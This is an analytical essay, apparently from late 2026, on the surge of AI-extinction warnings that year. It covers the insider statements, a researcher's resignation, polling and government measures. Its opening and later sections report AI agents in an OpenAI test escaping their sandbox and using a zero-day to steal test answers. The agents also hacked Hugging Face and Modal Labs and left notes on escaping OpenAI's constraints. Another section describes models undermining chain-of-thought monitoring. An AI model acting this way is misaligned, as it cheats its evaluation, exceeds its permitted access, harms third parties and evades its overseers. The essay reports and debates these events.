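In July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Reuters reported that a rogue agent began to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11 July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the models broke in to steal the answers to the test they were taking, and that OpenAI did not notice for several days. They used a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw not yet known to the software's makers. They also broke into a second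 company, Modal Labs. Reuters learned of another case in which an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, titled her article about it *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

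The breach gave a new reason to worry to some people, including the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had thought the idea of such an escape ridiculous. It also gave people who were already worried a respectable occasion to say so. These two effects are very hard to separate because they happened in the same week.

Within days, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It said that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not mention extinction. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that it also did not ask for a pause and that its signatories disagreed among themselves.

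The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. People are in a stronger position when they can see one another's names than when they each only think their colleagues are worried. Some comments went well beyond the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people had to slow it down "to survive".

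The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatures (267) were anonymous, even though the statement was mild, Amodei had signed it and Altman said OpenAI had helped to word it. Some of the 267 may dislike publicity, but the list is the best evidence from before September that a substantial number of laboratory employees held a view they did not want to put their names to.

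The list of signatures kept growing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had signed the statement himself, counted about 1,337 in *Import AI 467* and called such statements an "essential prerequisite" for dealing with the problem.

Some politicians were also speaking openly by then. *AI #179 Part 2*, a late-July issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders comparing AI to the comet that destroys the planet in the film *Don't Look Up* after people ignore scientists' warnings.

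### August and early September

In August Bill Gates told the New York Times that people who understood AI were very worried in private, but that few technology executives would admit it. He said they were telling one another to keep quiet because such talk was bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". He was describing preference falsification, with lost investment as the penalty for speaking openly. His account is second-hand, and he did not name the executives.

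Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, admitted in the summer of 2026 that he had played down his worries about AI. By July he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he had said he thought it fairly unlikely that a superintelligence would become an enemy of humanity. That answer may still have been sincere, since someone can hide how worried they are and still think the worst outcome unlikely.

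On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws told the laboratories in a letter that recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026). So these legislators already saw the summer's incidents as a warning four days before Coxon resigned.

On 6 September OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. They stayed at the office wondering "how to alert people to the significance of this". Three years later he strongly expected that AI progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

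Jakub Pachocki's main technical worry was about monitoring. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI avoids training on it so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it, and researchers can read it for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less reliable. The models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to train on, the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

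He concluded that no laboratory had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The best counterargument, in his view, was that defenders will need powerful AI to protect people from other AI. Nine days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

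### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September, two days after Pachocki's essay. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

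In the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear.

He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He was not exposing misconduct at Anthropic, although the headline calls him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make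 it cut corners.

Eighty-three minutes after Coxon's post about what AI's builders believe, Evan Hubinger, who led alignment research at Anthropic and still worked there, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. About three hours later, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI quoted Hubinger's post and called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying", though he did not know what probability to put on extinction.

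Others followed over the next day or so. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that his day job had been to think about how to stop it. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers.

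Lichtenberg reported that politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had led the Senate effort to block state AI laws in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders was promoting a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

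### The company heads call for a slower pace

Amodei (2026) joined in on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, though not stop. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

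He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

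Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Hassabis also agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to the idea.

In November, Amodei (2026) clarified in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He now wanted a law that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Coxon and Amodei agree that the danger is serious and that the race makes it worse, but someone who thinks the present course is a gamble with everyone's lives may not think that slowing it down is enough.

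### Why this resignation travelled further

Coxon's announcement got more than 115 million views within a day or two. That is about 19 times as many as Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI got in 2024, and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's got in its first 48 hours. These figures count views, and one person can account for several.

Lichtenberg exaggerates slightly in calling Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Leike complained that OpenAI put products before safety, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Coxon's blunter message probably helped, but Hawking and Yudkowsky had been just as blunt.

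Hubinger's support probably mattered more. His post had 40.2 million views when Zeteo collected the posts, and the Coxon post he quoted had 24.1 million. Anthropic would also find it much harder to dismiss the person it pays to work on the problem than a young researcher who had just quit after four months. Grace had argued that a respected person's word could act as a fire alarm, and Hubinger's post looks like a good example.

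Coxon also had help with publicity. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns of catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also asked safety groups to share his posts. He considered this normal practice and did not think anyone involved had expected such a response.

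The audience had also changed. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, and that polls turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, people who disliked the industry for other reasons were receptive to the worst claims about it. Repetition may then have made the claim more convincing, as in an availability cascade. Lichtenberg adds that cascades often start for more or less arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share a post first.

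All this helps explain why so many people listened, but we can infer little from it about whether the speakers had been hiding anything, because a person who has been saying the same thing for years can also attract a large audience.

### Who had been hiding a view?

Mowshowitz thought a preference cascade was under way before Coxon resigned, with people finally admitting that AI might well kill everyone. Comparing the main speakers' statements in 2026 with their earlier ones helps test this claim.

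| Speaker | Earlier record | What they said in 2026 | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" | Companies must slow down | Fear already published, support for slowing partly new |
| Altman | Wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | AI development may need pacing | Already published, though he had said it less in recent years |
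| Pachocki | Recalls being alarmed in 2023 | No laboratory can safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Probably held in part, and new in part |
| Dean Ball | Thought a hostile superintelligence fairly unlikely in 2025 | Admitted playing down his worries | Hidden, by his own account |
| Coxon | Signed the July letter | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Partly hidden until he resigned |
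| Hubinger | Had published research since 2019 on how AI could acquire the wrong goals | More than a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade | Already published |
| Turner | Had published research on why AI might seek power | Many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone | Already published |
| Sanders | Compared AI to a deadly comet in July | Superintelligence should be banned | Already published |
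| Cruz | Tried to block state AI laws in 2025 | The risk is "scary as hell" | Unknown |

The label fits Dean Ball best and Coxon fairly well, but it doesn't fit several of the people who drew the most attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes the same point about the wider field, since Hinton and Musk had also publicly estimated the risk at up to 20 per cent. Millions of people had just discovered a debate that researchers had been having in public for years.

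Even Coxon, Hubinger and Wolfe had signed the July letter under their own names, but they spoke more strongly in September. In July they endorsed a careful sentence about capabilities getting beyond human control, and about six weeks later they were discussing the deaths of everyone on Earth or how lucky humanity would have to be. This may still have been a cascade, because a person can have a low threshold for making a mild statement and a much higher one for making a frightening one. The order of the posts supports this, since Hubinger quoted Coxon and Wolfe quoted Hubinger. But Lambert noted that more established researchers had known Coxon meant to resign, so some of them may have decided what to say before they saw anyone else say it.

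New evidence explains more in Amodei's case. He says the summer's events changed his mind, and they are the kind of events that should. But in January he had already wished for more time, and in June his company had asked for a way to pause, so the breach seems to have strengthened a view he already held.

There is little evidence about the thousands of employees not in the table. Marks, Wang and Gates all said that many insiders were privately afraid, but they were describing other people, and Marks and Wang spoke after it had become easier to say so. AI Impacts' anonymous 2022 survey is better evidence. Nolan points out that the typical machine learning researcher in it gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe when asked specifically about losing control of AI. That is close to Hubinger's figure, but his was for the next ten years and the survey question had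 no deadline. A good test would be to count how many of the 267 anonymous signatories added their names after Coxon's posts.

Politicians are the hardest group to judge. Cruz may have been worried for some time, learned something new that week, or noticed that his voters were frightened. Lambert thought bandwagoning was the most likely explanation for some politicians, and two days is very little time to form a considered view about superintelligence.

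Mowshowitz's label seems to describe part of the industry but not the whole event. Some insiders revealed more than they had before, while the public mostly heard an old argument for the first time.

### What the sceptics say

Some critics think the warnings serve the industry. If so, people would be misrepresenting their views in the opposite direction, professing more fear than they feel. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which had resisted regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. He argued that AI executives instead drew attention to imaginary future harms so that politicians would neglect present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He noted that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it. Trent made a similar charge in September,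 calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

This explains some corporate statements better than it explains Coxon, who gave up his shares. It also doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, said it was ridiculous to call the breach a marketing stunt. OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, and the police had become involved. Newton accepted that a company might gain something from making its models look powerful, but doubted that this would outweigh the harm of admitting it could not control them. Kayser-Bril's theory also doesn't fit the statements of 2026 well, because Pachocki and Amodei were asking for binding rules.

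But companies can ask for rules that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought that Amodei believed what he was saying, but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already did much of the testing that he wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf also wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". This criticism is more convincing than the charge that the warnings are marketing, because it doesn't require hundreds of people to be lying. It is a good reason to distrust Amodei's remedies, but only weak evidence that the danger is unreal.

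Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected to the authority that the public gave these speakers. He found it odd that a junior researcher had caused a panic by repeating what Bostrom and Hawking had said years before. In his view, the industry has spread a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and journalists have let the industry set the terms of the debate. He is right that building AI does not make someone an expert on human extinction. But his objection is to who is speaking and how, and people outside the industry can check at least some of what they say. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach, for example.

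Lambert thought the insiders were sincere but out of touch. He described people at the laboratories, and at Anthropic especially, as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, their agreement counts for less than it seems to. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Wang all worked for one company, which attracts people who already fear AI and supplied nearly half of the July signatures. Like the later guesses in the urn game, their opinions are not independent. Lambert also pointed out that people who were right about AI's progress so far may still be wrong about what comes next.

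He found some reassurance in the breach. The agents had been pursuing the task OpenAI gave them, using means nobody knew they had, and he thought this was closer to obedience than to revolt. A reader replied that outside investigators had found that the agents knew Hugging Face was out of bounds and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely limited what they did. OpenAI also had not intended them to work together. A system that does whatever it is told, by any means available, becomes dangerous as soon as someone gives it a bad instruction.

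Gary Marcus has long objected that systems built on language models are too unreliable to become superintelligent, and that the nearer danger is people trusting them too much. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 make it harder to argue that such systems cannot reason well. His point about reliability still has some force, but it is not very comforting, since OpenAI's agents broke into two companies despite being unreliable.

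Security researchers mostly wanted to talk about break-ins that had already happened. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents," Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg thought better security was an easier place to start than alignment, though he did not claim to know the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less sure that the old methods would be enough, because they were designed for human attackers and 10,000 coordinated AI agents do not need to sleep.

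The companies first described the break-ins much as Dinaburg did. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems three times during tests. It called these mainly operational failures, because it had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. By September it had found a fourth case and gave more weight to the models' behavior. It said the faulty set-ups had made the break-ins possible, but the models had carried them out because of biased reasoning and recklessness.

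## What the public believed, 2023 to 2026

The people who spoke up in September 2026 were mostly insiders and politicians. Polls can show whether the wider public also changed its mind, but only if they repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data, a research publisher, notes that long-running data of this kind on AI are rare.

### Before September

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while the share among younger adults was still rising in 2026.

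Other series show a later change. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. It was 46 per cent in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years before they became less favourable in 2026.

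Americans' worry about extinction from AI fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose almost to its earlier level by spring 2026. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI would end the human race. YouGov found 43 per cent that November. The figure was 36 per cent by the end of 2024, as the trade site MarketingProfs reported. It then rose to 37 per cent in March 2025, 43 per cent that June and 45 per cent in spring 2026.

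So five months before Coxon resigned, about as many Americans worried about extinction as three years earlier. The first reading may have been unusually high, since YouGov took it less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The later samples were much smaller, and the most recent ones have a margin of error of about 4 points. The dip in 2024 is probably real, but the difference between 43 and 45 per cent is within that margin.

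### Five polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of respondents said AI was moving too fast.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in brief | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats / independents / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64 / 60 / 54 |
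| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 55% (12 stop, 43 slow down) | 68 / 58 / 41 |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30 stop, 47 slow down) | Not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% | 76 / counted with the party they lean to / 54 |
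| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82 / 74 / 59 |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled people about a week apart on how fast AI should be developed, and their results differed by 22 points. Most of that gap probably comes from the wording. CBS offered four speeds and gave no reason to prefer any of them. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and attached a safety check to the two cautious answers, so anyone who chose the current pace was rejecting the check. The check also makes stopping sound temporary, which may be why 30 per cent chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll and only 12 per cent did in the CBS poll.

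Poll results also depend on whether people can say they are unsure. On 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast. Opinion had not fallen when YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent less than three weeks later. The three answers in the earlier poll add up to 100 per cent, so it apparently had no "not sure" option, while about 12 per cent of people in the later poll gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 74 per cent (65 out of 88) said too quickly. The same calculation gives 75 per cent for Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from February. The September warnings did not create this majority.

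### What changed in September

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the question in the Economist/YouGov polls. The late-July figures below come from YouGov.

| Says AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | Late July | 2–5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 65% | 63% | 71% |
| Democrats | 71% | 68% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Republicans | 66% | 56% | 59% |

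The total rose by 8 points between July and October. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the October figure covers registered voters and the earlier two cover all Americans. Registered voters are older on average, and in the June poll people over 45 were less likely than younger adults to think the pace about right. Fewer people were unsure in October, too, and among those with an opinion the rise was smaller, from 71 to 76 per cent.

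Even so, public opinion probably did shift somewhat. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a separate poll of 18–21 September, also describes growing concern. But a gain of 5 or 8 points is small compared with the change in what executives and senators were saying.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question grew from 5 points to 12 and then to 23, a larger change than in the country as a whole. It was already widening before Coxon resigned, so the events of September can't have started it. In the middle of that month, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats made his position a campaign issue. Zaller's account of elite influence, in which attentive people on each side follow their own leaders, predicts roughly this result. The CBS poll, taken just after Trump spoke, found only 41 per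 cent of Republicans in favour of slowing or stopping. In the AP-NORC poll a week later, 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, but some Republicans may share the worry and reject the remedy because Trump opposes it.

The parties still agree on other points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that similar shares of both parties' supporters want the government to keep AI under human control. Neither party has gained much from this. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

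"Preference cascade" is therefore mostly the wrong term for what happened among the general public. A majority had been telling pollsters for months that AI was moving too fast. People don't seem embarrassed to say so, since the highest of the five figures came from Quinnipiac, whose respondents have to tell a stranger their answer over the phone. They might still have kept quiet among friends because they thought few others agreed, but none of these questions covered what respondents thought other people believed.

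### Extinction and loss of control

How many Americans believe that AI might kill everyone depends even more on the question.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 45 per cent in YouGov's poll from that spring said they were "concerned", which is a weaker claim, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100 may still be very concerned about so bad an outcome.

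The September figures are higher. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70 per cent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among Trump voters. Some 17 per cent were almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, and 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites Quinnipiac's finding that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival".

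The 27 per cent figure and the 73 per cent figure from four months later are not directly comparable, because the September questions asked people to accept much less. A respondent could agree that AI might threaten human survival without thinking it likely to cause extinction. Without a September reading of the YouGov question, we can't tell how much belief in extinction changed.

Some of these answers are also rather imprecise. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the 45 per cent for AI alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but clearly few people add up separate risks before they answer. In April 2023, YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

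Roser left out polls that draw on panels anyone can join, as YouGov's do. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3 per cent in a random sample. Careless and joking respondents inflate rare and extreme answers most, so such panels are a poor way to count people who are certain of doom. They are better for following a trend, if the pollster keeps its methods the same.

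The Politico poll is another example of how answer options affect results. It found that 48 per cent agreed AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development (58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters). In the CBS poll that same month, only 12 per cent wanted companies to stop, but CBS had also offered slowing down as an option, and most people who wanted caution chose it. The Politico poll also found that 26 per cent agreed with the sceptics that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

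More people worry about losing control of AI than about extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 80 per cent were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and in the AP-NORC poll about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some of them may have been thinking of a computer turning down a loan application rather than runaway superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) used wording closer to the researchers' fear and found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

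A finding from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, seems to contradict all this. According to a widely repeated summary of its research, concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

Seismic did that fieldwork in June 2025, so the 67 per cent presumably comes from an earlier survey, which may have used a different question or covered different countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, two of whose writers work for the foundation, cites the same research as showing that concern was holding steady at around 60 per cent. Both claims can hardly be true of the same question. YouGov's American series shows a smaller fall, from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent at the end of 2024, but it was back at 43 per cent by June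 2025. A dip followed by a recovery seems much more likely than a collapse.

### Agreement without urgency

In the poll Jain reported, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. About 2 per cent both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so most of those who listed AI had some other reason.

That seems an odd response to a risk of extinction. Some of these voters may think extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have given an answer they had never considered before and wouldn't act on. In any of these cases, few of them are likely to base their vote on the risk.

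Public concern about AI was low but rising. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but had risen more than any other issue over the past year. In 2026, AI also entered the top ten in the annual fear survey by Chapman University in California for the first time. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fear of AI harming the political process came third and fear of it harming the economy came seventh. Chapman published the results in October but collected the answers in the spring, so the September warnings did not cause this result either.

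The pattern looks similar outside the United States. Researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any answers. About 9 per cent mentioned AI, against 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. People who agree that AI is a risk when a pollster mentions it might not have raised it themselves. Europeans are also less gloomy about AI at work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60 per cent viewed it positively, although 84 per cent wanted it carefully managed.

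### The turn against data centres

One AI issue did get Americans to public meetings. Early in 2026 opinion turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21 per cent supported them. It appears to have polled people in February and March, when Lichtenberg says opinion turned. In May, Gallup reported that about seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them. Opposition may have grown by less than 20 points between the polls, because 30 per cent of Annenberg's respondents took neither side and Gallup may have given people less opportunity to do so.

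Their reasons were mostly practical. In February, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 24 per cent named blackouts. Job losses came third, with 21 per cent. By one count, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, and the number of groups had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. In November people also voted on data centres in local ballot measures.

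These people are far better organised than those who fear extinction, and a politician may reasonably take both groups to be hostile to AI. But someone who objects to a noisy building and a higher power bill might be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere and paid for its own electricity, which would do nothing to prevent people from losing control of AI.

### Which warnings make people act

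*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should talk less about extinction for this reason. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers counted these choices to rank the messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale would let them call everything important.

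Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about extinction last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of the six. The researchers suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and better remember dangers they can connect to their own lives. Americans also rarely searched for "AI extinction", even after the prominent warnings of 2023, and few searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots.

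The experiment's ranking can't show whether the bottom message moves nobody or moves people only slightly less than the top one. Picking a message is also much easier than calling a senator. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower a whole theme's score, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

A British trial avoids at least one of these problems by including a real petition. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, reported on 3,467 British adults whom it had randomly assigned to read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed the petition for regulation. Extinction came last in both countries, under two different methods, though the results for jobs differed.

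Talking about extinction may still not harm other causes. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians suggests that talking about extinction can also persuade a small, well-chosen audience.

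All this research predates September 2026. Coxon's message was about extinction and still spread very widely, which the theory would not have predicted. But the researchers were not measuring actions like viewing a post. Better evidence against the theory would be a repeat test of the same 18 messages in which extinction ranked higher than before, or a petition or donation drive about extinction that drew as many people as the ones about data centres. So would a rise in the share of voters who name loss of control as a top issue without mentioning jobs or electricity.

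The Hugging Face breach makes such a test harder to interpret. It gave people a real company and a real break-in to picture, which the researchers said extinction messages lacked. If those messages work better now, the old ranking would be out of date, but the researchers' explanation for it could still be right.

### Whether attention lasted

Interest in AI had not vanished by late autumn. In an Ipsos poll of 9–13 October that Roser cites, 17 per cent of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good. On 5 November, YouGov again asked Americans about AI's effects on society (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026). The Economist/YouGov poll of 20–23 November, listed in YouGov (2026), still included questions about the pace and regulation of AI, after the midterm elections and more than ten weeks after Coxon's resignation.

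Pollsters choose questions that their clients find newsworthy, so their choice of questions is better evidence of what editors care about than of what voters care about. Downs would expect enthusiasm for a slowdown to cool once people learned what they would have to give up, and public debate about that had hardly begun. The most useful figure to track is the share of people who name AI as one of their most important issues, which was 6 per cent in early June. Most people could favour slower AI development for years without that share rising.

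## What governments and companies did in 2026

By early December 2026, the United States had no federal law that limited how capable an AI system could be or forced a laboratory to stop training one. Governments and companies had taken many weaker measures, some of them before most people had heard of Jacob Coxon. The value of each measure depends on whether it is binding, whom it binds, when it takes effect, and whether complying with it would slow or stop the development of a dangerous system.

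### June to August

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* cites a Politico report that a May draft allowed 90 days for the review. The White House withdrew that draft, and the signed order allows up to 30 days. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

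Companies take part voluntarily. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order that rules out using it to create compulsory licences or permits. OpenAI said it would comply. But even a company that cooperates fully can use a new model internally before showing it to anyone else. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a newsletter from that week, quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten on this gap. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. Automated AI research would happen through internal use, so the order does little about the danger that most worries Pachocki and Amodei. The tests that decide which models the order covers also measure only hacking ability.

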